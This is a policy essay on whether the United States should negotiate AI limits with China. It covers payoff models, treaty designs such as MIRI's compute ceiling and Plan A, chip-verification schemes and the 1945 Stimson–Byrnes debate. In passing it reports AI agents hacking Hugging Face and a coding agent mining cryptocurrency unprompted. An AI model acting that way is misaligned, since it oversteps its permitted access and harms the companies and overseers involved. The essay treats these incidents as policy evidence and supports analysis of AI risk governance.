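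Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone. Then they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further. The last column of the table shows how likely Chinese restraint must be before the United States would do better by holding back too.

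| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of Chinese restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even at 100%, only a tie |
| Cooperation also brings gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
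| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

If p is the chance that China holds back, restraint in the fourth version is worth 5p to the United States, while racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one third. The payoffs are illustrative, so neither 33% nor 11% is an estimate.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the gains from cooperation, which a sceptic of talks is likely to doubt. With these numbers, the dangers of a race and doubts about the value of victory are not enough to make restraint the better choice without those gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival, but they leave this out of their numbers. If a mutual race were bad enough to be worth less than 0, the United States would do better to hold back even if China raced.

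*The Manhattan Trap* gives another example of how information could matter. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will race. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would do better to hold back, even though the risk of losing control would still be 10%.

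American officials have given two different reasons for not slowing down. Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that this reason depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. A few days later, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes that would want to keep racing even if China stopped.

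*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes to address mistrust through a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, but wouldn't have to trust the other's intentions. The Center for American Progress also argues from self-interest. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party fears that a rogue AI could cause chaos and threaten its rule, and that the party sees American labs as the most likely source. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to learn how Washington was managing the danger.

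The think tank wants American officials to begin with a technical briefing on the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The idea comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. She argues that honestly showing China what American researchers are seeing could be very influential. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that Beijing may reconsider its refusal to slow down as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A coding agent at Alibaba has already caused a small scare by mining cryptocurrency without being asked to.

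But a briefing on how American AI agents broke into another company would also show Chinese officials how good American AI had become at hacking. They might leave more worried about the United States than about losing control of AI.

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections work best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on what it was building. Developers could also keep the computers used for training separate from those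 used by armed forces.

This is only partly convincing. Satellites can't show what the AI inside a data centre is doing, so inspectors would have to look more closely, which would put more secrets at risk. Katzke and Futerman answer that governments would accept some leaks to avoid something as dangerous as a race, and that inspections don't have to be perfect. With their numbers, even weak evidence of restraint would be enough, but with a 33% threshold, inspectors would have to find out considerably more.

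### Preparing before a crisis

Supporters of early talks also point to how much work an agreement requires. Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe some of it. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a slowdown, which could be a ceiling on what models can do or on how much compute goes into research. Someone would then have to check that they complied, and governments would have to enforce the standard and extend it abroad. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

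Arms control treaties can take many years to come into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990. American doubts about checking Soviet compliance were one of the main obstacles. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend drawing on this Joint Verification Experiment for ideas for AI.

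A crisis can speed up diplomacy without resolving the disputes that held it back. American and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made both governments more willing to sign one, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides still couldn't agree on inspections.

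*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that concrete joint measures might need "some accident or crisis" first. If he is right, early talks might produce very little for a while but still be worth holding, because officials would have draft measures ready when their leaders suddenly wanted them. Otherwise, they would have to work out definitions and inspections during an emergency, possibly while each government suspected the other of causing it.

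One objection is that the United States could do much of this work alone, since American engineers don't need Chinese permission to develop better ways of monitoring chips. They might also prepare for the wrong technology. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any limit on large data centres useless.

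But some preparation needs both governments. Chinese officials would have to say which equipment they would allow into their data centres and which incidents they would report. They would also have to decide who speaks for China, since several agencies there oversee AI. If inspections can work only while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, waiting would use up the years when an agreement would be easiest to check.

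### A lead that may not last

The bargaining argument is that a country which may lose its lead should trade some of it away while others will still give something in return. This depends on the assumptions that the lead is likely to shrink, that China wants something the United States could give, and that a Chinese promise would be worth more than whatever Washington gave up.

Brundage and Werner make the best case for the first assumption. They wrote in April 2025 that export controls had slowed China but were "only postponing the inevitable", because China had plenty of skilled engineers and Washington couldn't keep it short of compute forever. A tenfold increase in compute also improves a model by much less than ten times, which makes it hard for the leader to keep extending its lead. Chinese leaders hadn't yet treated AI as a matter of survival. If they did, China could build a data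 centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Brundage and Werner therefore wanted Washington to use the time before Beijing fully mobilised its industry.

The United States is still ahead, by roughly three to eight months on most 2026 estimates, but its lead seems to be worth less in negotiations than it was. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an adviser to the Chinese government says China may no longer feel the need to ask, because its labs have released so many impressive models since April. Dropping that condition would make talks easier to start, but offering American chips may also win fewer concessions.

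A supporter of the lead-first strategy would answer that the United States could just as easily get more from China by waiting. If AI that improves itself is now widening the American lead, a president who makes a deal early will get too little in return. The exchange would also be uneven, because China could quickly withdraw a promise to slow down and still keep the American chips for years.

Washington could reduce this second problem by offering concessions it can withdraw. For example, it could let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and cut them off if China broke the agreement. This would give China less than a sale of chips, so China would presumably offer less in return. The first problem has no such remedy. A president confident the lead will grow has no reason to accept the bargaining argument, although the dangers of racing and the time needed to prepare would still be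 reasons to talk.

Some supporters of talks would reject this kind of trade. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest and argues that existential risks must not be used as leverage. She wants each government to see what the other fears and how it is responding, so that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Keeping chips out of the talks would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it would also prevent Washington from offering concessions on chips, which China has asked for most often.

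### The fear that China would stall

Many people distrust talks because China could use them to gain time. Chinese negotiators might attend every meeting, ask for more studies and agree to nothing, while Chinese companies caught up. The Center for American Progress acknowledges critics who doubt China's good faith and think cooperation would weaken the United States.

Chinese state media have made the same accusation in reverse, calling Amodei's proposed slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI. Both suspicions are reasonable, since the country behind gains from any delay that binds only the leader, while a freeze on everyone preserves the leader's advantage.

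Stalling works only if the other side gives something up while the talks go on. If American companies kept working and the export controls stayed in place, a year of pointless meetings would delay both countries equally. The danger is that officials might postpone a new control, or approve a chip sale, to avoid giving Chinese diplomats a reason to walk out. Washington has already made this kind of concession, when it delayed a major expansion of export controls as part of the 2025 trade truce. The Center for American Progress sees "little downside" in serious engagement, but that is true only if the government can avoid such concessions.

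A president could reduce the danger by offering concessions only in return for limits that Washington could check, rather than for meetings, and by setting an end date for any pause during the negotiations. If China stalled, American companies could resume work when the pause expired, without anyone having to declare the talks a failure.

Keeping the talks from becoming empty is harder. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier official dialogue, says China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. American officials struggle to find Chinese counterparts who can do more than repeat prepared statements. Academics and retired officials talk more freely in unofficial meetings, but American officials allege that China sends spies to these meetings. The 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters while the Chinese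 wanted a broader conversation.

The Center for American Progress asks for little at first. It wanted the September session to set up an emergency line, start defining a "genuine security threat" and set a date for a working group. It also wanted the presidents to issue a joint statement. Chinese state television had proposed separating genuine threats from technological competition, so American diplomats could start from a Chinese proposal.

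The think tank also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might gain from doing so even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers would then be less likely to lose control of their own models. As a precedent, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since a stolen Soviet warhead would have threatened Americans too. Unlike those devices, which don't make a warhead more powerful, a technique that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it more useful to an army, so Washington would have to choose carefully what to publish.

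### Wanting talks and a lead

Many supporters of talks also want the United States to stay ahead. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, called for AI arms control in the magazine Foreign Affairs in October 2023, before the two governments had held any formal AI talks. Allison has also written that the United States "can compete—and win". Brundage and Werner want both American leadership and an agreement, much as the Cold War rivals competed to sell nuclear power stations while signing arms control treaties. Brundage and Werner also propose reassuring Beijing that Washington doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese Communist Party's rule.

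In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, argues that the United States should compete hard in ordinary AI products and even drone warfare, but should agree with China that nobody will build superintelligence. He would back the agreement with a threat of cyberattacks on data centres used to break it, so his plan combines talks with something close to MAIM. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that a country can protect a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But work on ordinary products and work on superintelligence use many of the same chips and researchers. A company that improved its products for long enough might come close to superintelligence without ever having decided to build it.

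Some on the American right have also welcomed an agreement. Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, praised Trump for discussing AI guardrails with Xi in May. The article appeared on the website of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, called on the two leaders to agree a treaty to end reckless competition.

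Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Fortune magazine in September 2026 that Trump and Xi would deserve a shared Nobel Peace Prize for an AI deal, which he compared to "a one-page document". Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports that Altman wants common rules for developing, testing and monitoring AI, which developers would have to meet before going further. The two countries or an international body would oversee compliance. He doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough by itself.

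One page could probably hold the principles, but not the definitions and inspection rights needed to determine when a developer should stop. Negotiators took decades to work those out for nuclear tests. Altman is also asking for more than the Center for American Progress, which would initially accept a working group and an emergency line.

Altman's proposal is the hardest to reconcile with a growing American lead. In July 2024 he argued in the Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one, and *The Manhattan Trap* lists that article among the arguments for racing. He now wants oversight to prevent either country from "running away" with too much power. Brundage and Werner would ask China to trust that a leading United States will leave the Communist Party alone. Altman's terms would keep the United States from getting far enough ahead to break such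 a promise safely, which would make them more attractive to China but harder for American supporters of a decisive lead to accept.

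## What an early agreement would limit and how it would be checked

Two groups have described what a binding agreement would require of each country. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. Under either plan, the United States would stop using its advantage in chips to pull further ahead.

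### A treaty that halts development

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues prefer a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

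To enforce the ceiling, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A limit on computation would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors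 would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems. Governments would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, so they could start before they were ready to accept the whole treaty.

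Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The lead might not disappear at once, because people could keep using existing models and Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match America's best. But American companies could no longer use their extra chips to extend it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable, and because an American pause without China might gain only about six months.

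### A shared slowdown until 2040

The second design, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls Plan A, would let AI keep improving. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo explained its principles in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The interview page gives the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

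Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario that its writer contributed to. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president offers China a deal in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Companies stop building more capable models until both governments are confident that nobody can steal them, and resume in January 2030. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They build it in 2040, ten years later than they would have without the deal.

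Plan A would deliberately give up the American lead. Companies would have to publish their research, and Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up so that nobody has a monopoly. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, gives the plan's figures for compute. The United States' share of the world's total would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and other countries would have 45%. The American advantage over China would therefore fall from ten to one to less than two to one.

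Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed everything newer, the United States would regain its ten-to-one advantage in chips. But China would still know everything that American companies had published.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | A shared ceiling that rises, then stops at the level of top experts |
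| Research | A ban on work towards superintelligence | Companies publish their research |
| Length | Until development is safe, possibly decades | About 11 years |
| American lead | The United States gives it up | China catches up in algorithms and narrows the gap in chips |

The designs treat research in opposite ways. One critic of Plan A worried that if companies published everything, somebody would discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Also, if secrecy meant that only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

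Plan A does not put China permanently in second place, a position Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. But avoiding that outcome would make it harder for an American president to win domestic support for the plan.

### Looking inside a data centre

Inspectors would have to confirm what the declared data centres were doing and find any that a government had hidden.

Some checks could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. The time a chip takes to respond to a signal could also show roughly where it is, but this would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one.

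Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, describes a way to find out. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic, and the operator commits to a record that it can't later change. Inspectors then pick random samples and examine them on computers with no outside connection, repeating some of the calculations. This could reveal whether the operator was training a new model or only running an approved one.

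Sampling keeps the work manageable. If an operator had falsified 1% of the records, a random sample of 500 would have a less than 1% chance of missing all the false ones (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). This assumes that the devices recorded everything and that nobody had tampered with them. Davidson thinks this would be very hard to guarantee, especially if a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses.

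Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates a few years for data centres "if serious efforts are made". It says that inspectors could check some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment. *If you can't trust then verify*, which explains one proposed system, says that many pieces still need extensive work. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Plan A estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

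The same equipment could let governments spy on their own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that if most of the economy ran on AI, access to the data centres running it would expose almost everything people did. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance could be worse without a deal.

### Following the hidden chips

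Suppose China signed the MIRI treaty after hiding 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the cluster would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. That is a quarter of the computation DeepSeek used for R1. A run 100 times larger than the limit would take just over three years.

American officials would have that time to notice chips missing from sales records or a building that used too much electricity. A researcher might also report the project. The officials could then demand an inspection and, if China refused, move on to sanctions and eventually sabotage. The low ceiling helps because a cheating country would break the rules long before it had a model far beyond today's. But with 10,000 hidden chips, the larger run would take less than four months. Better algorithms would shorten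 it further, which is another reason for the research ban.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving so many chips in place could make breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using safe AI, and relies on inspections and enforcement to stop a breakout.

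AI Futures Project's *Plan A* allows for the possibility of a much larger secret project and assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. According to a reader's quotation in the discussion of the plan, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear proof. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

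Even so, a project of that size would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that runaway self-improvement would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute. With a hundredth, it would take about 36 times as long, so a process that the legal projects could complete in four months would take the secret one 12 years. That fits the group's estimate of more than a decade. But the group thinks each tenfold cut could slow progress by a factor of anywhere from 3.5 to 8, which would put the total between four and 21 years.

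American analysts would look for a secret Chinese project by comparing chip factories' output and customer records with the chips in licensed data centres. A gap might only be an accounting error, so they would need other evidence before accusing China. Under the plan, better auditing and reliable lie detectors would help later, but engineers still have to develop both. A secret project could also save years by stealing a finished model, so the plan delays further progress until both sides trust their security.

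Both designs require governments to find almost every chip. Plan A estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and Astral Codex Ten puts the share they could locate at 98.5%. Large sites are hard to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI already maps American ones from satellite images and building permits. The remaining 1.5% is more troubling because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

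Epoch AI, cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, hiding the same percentage of it would conceal about 3.3 times as much compute after one year and almost 11 times as much after two, which is a reason not to wait.

### When a government stops hiding

A country could cheat much faster by using its declared data centres. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, which might leave the other side only hours to respond.

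Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep working. If either side broke the deal, each would lose the computers it had built since signing.

Davidson mainly doubts whether the victim of a violation would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China might not destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in retaliation, the same fear that deters a nuclear attack. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s could make up most of the physical economy.

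Davidson suggests that governments first limit chips and factories and let software improve slowly, since adding hardware later would be much easier than destroying it. But new software might leak to secret projects. The AI Futures Project says a version of Plan A that limits compute is worth working out, and Davidson still supports the plan's basic logic.

If the deal collapsed, many more countries could also be close to superintelligence than are today. Davidson worries that China might win the new race, because it would have caught up in algorithms and has a stronger industrial base. Plan A predicts that the destruction of new data centres would slow everyone down again. It also aims to finish within a decade or two because it doesn't expect the deal to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments failed to destroy the new computers,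 a collapse could leave the United States worse off than if it had never signed.

### Disputes and other countries

Neither government would want an ordinary disagreement to escalate to destroying data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling one. In one episode of Plan A's scenario, American regulators want to ban a new technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this arrangement would be better than the present situation. Under MIRI's proposal, disputes could go to an executive council, but with two founding members it could easily deadlock.

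Other governments would have demands too. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have leverage. Some are home to companies that the chip supply depends on, and they could ask for security guarantees or exemptions. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept foreign data centres that another country was prepared to destroy.

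Astral Codex Ten expects other countries to join in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but says their participation "isn't strictly necessary". Scher and colleagues also expect benefits and, if needed, sanctions to bring in nearly everyone. They are probably right that few countries could resist Washington and Beijing together for long. But Taiwan's factories make many of the chips that both plans need to track, so its cooperation looks necessary from the start.

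### What can start without a treaty

The United States could prepare for either agreement while continuing to compete. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to develop the checking equipment, set up places to test the hardware, and arrange construction of one fully verifiable data centre. The same list of proposals includes extending the American lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that the proposals should be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own research.

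IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute abroad without anyone's permission. This would help in a later search for hidden chips and, if there were no agreement, would show an American president how fast China was building compute. Chip tracking and whistleblower protection, which Kokotajlo recommends, wouldn't require American companies to slow down either. Tracking would also make export controls easier to enforce, so supporters of a decisive lead have a reason to want it too.

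Some of Kokotajlo's other proposals would slow American companies. One would require them to use 80% of their compute for customers, leaving 20% for research and development. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The United States would then lose part of its lead before China had agreed to anything, unless Chinese progress also slowed, which he expects.

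Engineers could begin with equipment that lets existing data centres run models but not train them. American companies could install it at one site and pay hackers to try to defeat it. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had tested, so the US government could publish the design and let Chinese engineers try to break a copy of the device. They could do this without seeing any American models.

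## What Stimson and Byrnes proposed in 1945

In September 1945 President Harry Truman was getting conflicting advice about how to use the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted to propose an agreement on controlling the bomb directly to the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, wanted to negotiate the peace in Europe first, with the bomb as implicit leverage. Both men knew their country was ahead, whereas a president dealing with AI today cannot be sure. They disagreed about what the United States could gain from its lead and how much harm waiting would do.

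Stimson was a Republican lawyer, almost 78 years old. He had already been secretary of war under one president and secretary of state under another, and he had devoted much of his career to preventing or containing war (Malloy 2009, *Four Days in May*). Byrnes was a Democrat from South Carolina who had been a senator and a Supreme Court justice before helping Franklin Roosevelt run the wartime economy. Truman made him secretary of state in July 1945.

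Stimson and Byrnes inherited a policy of keeping the Soviet Union out of the atomic bomb project. In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, Bernstein (1975) describes how Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would pass on information about the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to approach Moscow before the bomb existed. Roosevelt seemed to agree, but a few weeks later he and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project as a step towards international control, and decided to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets.

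That same month, two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body whose inspectors could enter every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal on to Roosevelt.

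### How Stimson changed his mind

For much of 1945, Stimson's position was close to the one Byrnes later took. Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that when Stimson gave Truman his first full briefing on the bomb in April, he wrote that the United States almost certainly couldn't remain the only country with it indefinitely. But he also expected to benefit from the American lead while it lasted. In mid-May, according to Burr's summary of his diary in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), he thought Washington held "a royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow and called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy.

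Stimson and Truman met on 6 June and, by Burr's account, agreed that an atomic energy partnership with the Soviet Union would depend on "quid pro quos", namely settlements of the disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Stimson also outlined a system of control in which every country would make its atomic work public and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. The United States would reveal no secrets until the system was in place. If the Soviets refused to join, he thought, the United States could build up enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless.

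At the Potsdam conference in July, where the Allied leaders met after Germany's defeat, Stimson began to demand more of the Soviet Union because dealing with its officials in person had discouraged him. He told Truman in a memorandum that no system of control could work if it relied on a country governed through secret police, and suggested considering how the American monopoly might be used to change the Soviet state. Truman and Byrnes decided to tell Stalin as little as possible. On 24 July Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force but said nothing about future talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

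Seven weeks later Stimson gave up both conditions. In the letter accompanying his proposal (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*), he reminded the president of their conversation at Potsdam and said he still wanted the Soviet government to respect individual liberty. But he had concluded that the bomb could not be "a direct lever" to produce that change, because Soviet leaders would resent the demand so much that an agreement would become less likely. He expected any change to be slow and thought cooperation on the bomb would probably speed it up.

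Over the summer, Stimson changed his view of what pressure could achieve, though his low opinion of the Soviet system seems to have changed very little. His proposal is harder to dismiss as naive because he had recently argued against it himself.

### The memorandum of 11 September

Stimson argued that because Britain was already a partner in the bomb, the Soviet Union would see an Anglo-American bloc if it were left out. Unless the Soviets were invited in, he expected them to respond with a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character", which he said might already have started.

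He then asks how long the United States can safely enjoy its superiority while it pursues its aims in the peace talks. His advisers disagreed about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Bush and Conant had said three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said twenty. Stimson does not choose between these estimates, arguing that the date matters much less than whether the Soviets are "willing and cooperative partners" when they get the bomb.

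This is a sensible way to decide when a forecast is poor, but it overlooks how much the length of the monopoly matters. Twenty years would give the United States time to settle the peace, try several approaches to Moscow and perhaps deal with a different Soviet leader, while four years might allow one serious attempt. The longer the lead, the less a president loses by waiting, unless waiting spoils the later negotiation.

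Stimson argued that if the United States failed to approach the Soviets now about sharing control of the bomb, and merely went on negotiating with them "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", their distrust would grow and they would work harder on a bomb of their own. Once they had built one out of such distrust, he thought, the kind of agreement that the world might desperately need would be much less likely. By his reasoning, the United States could bring this about without threatening the Soviet Union, just by continuing ordinary diplomacy while it had the bomb and said nothing about sharing control of it.

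Stimson admits that an early approach would be a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets get their bomb "a little sooner". If, for example, they needed ten years without an American approach and nine after a failed one, the United States would lose a year of its monopoly. He judges that risk smaller than the risk of permanently damaging relations, because he wants a bargain that will last "not for five or for twenty years, but forever". He doesn't estimate how likely the Soviets were to accept a bargain, or to keep their word if they did.

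The offer itself has four parts:

- The United States would stop improving and making atomic bombs, provided that Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same.
- It would impound the bombs it already had.
- None of the three countries would use an atomic bomb in war unless all three governments consented.
- They might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

These terms were formally equal for the three countries but would have affected them very differently. The Soviet Union would have stopped work before it had a single bomb. The United States would have kept its bombs on American soil, along with the factories and the people who knew how to make more. It could have broken out of the agreement within days, while Soviet engineers would have needed years to build a bomb. In return, the Soviet Union would have gained a veto over American use of the bomb,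 but only for as long as the United States respected it. A freeze on AI at today's levels would put China in a position similar to the Soviet Union's.

Stimson's September memorandum relies on trust and doesn't mention inspection, which his own plan in June had depended on. He writes that the chief lesson of his long life is that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to ...". This is a weak basis for an agreement on atomic weapons, though it may be sound advice about colleagues. A Soviet leader could have signed, continued weapons work in secret and learned from the American offer that Washington wasn't checking.

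Stimson cared most about who made the offer and the order in which countries were brought in. Washington would first talk to the British and then make a direct proposal to the Soviets, with British backing but "peculiarly the proposal of the United States". France and China would come in after the three had agreed, and the United Nations last. He thought Soviet leaders wouldn't take a proposal seriously if it came from a group including many small countries, or if it followed a series of open or implied threats. He also called American success in making the bomb "a most potent lever" for getting the proposal accepted. He still saw the bomb as a source of bargaining power, but he wanted to use that power to get an agreement on the bomb itself, without bringing Poland and Romania into the talks.

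Stimson weakened the case for urgency by saying he would make the approach "just as soon as our immediate political considerations make it appropriate". Byrnes could have accepted those words without changing his plans, since he was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister and considered that meeting a very good reason to wait.

### What Byrnes wanted the bomb for

Byrnes had formed his view in the spring, on the Interim Committee, a small group of officials Stimson had assembled to advise on the bomb. At its meeting on 31 May, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer favoured telling the Soviets about the project in general terms, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wondered about inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes objected that if Stalin were told even in general terms, he would ask to become a partner. He wanted the United States to pursue research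 and production as fast as possible to stay ahead, while also trying to improve relations with Moscow. The committee broadly adopted his position. In the Department of Energy's words, Byrnes hoped that the monopoly would make the Soviets "more manageable".

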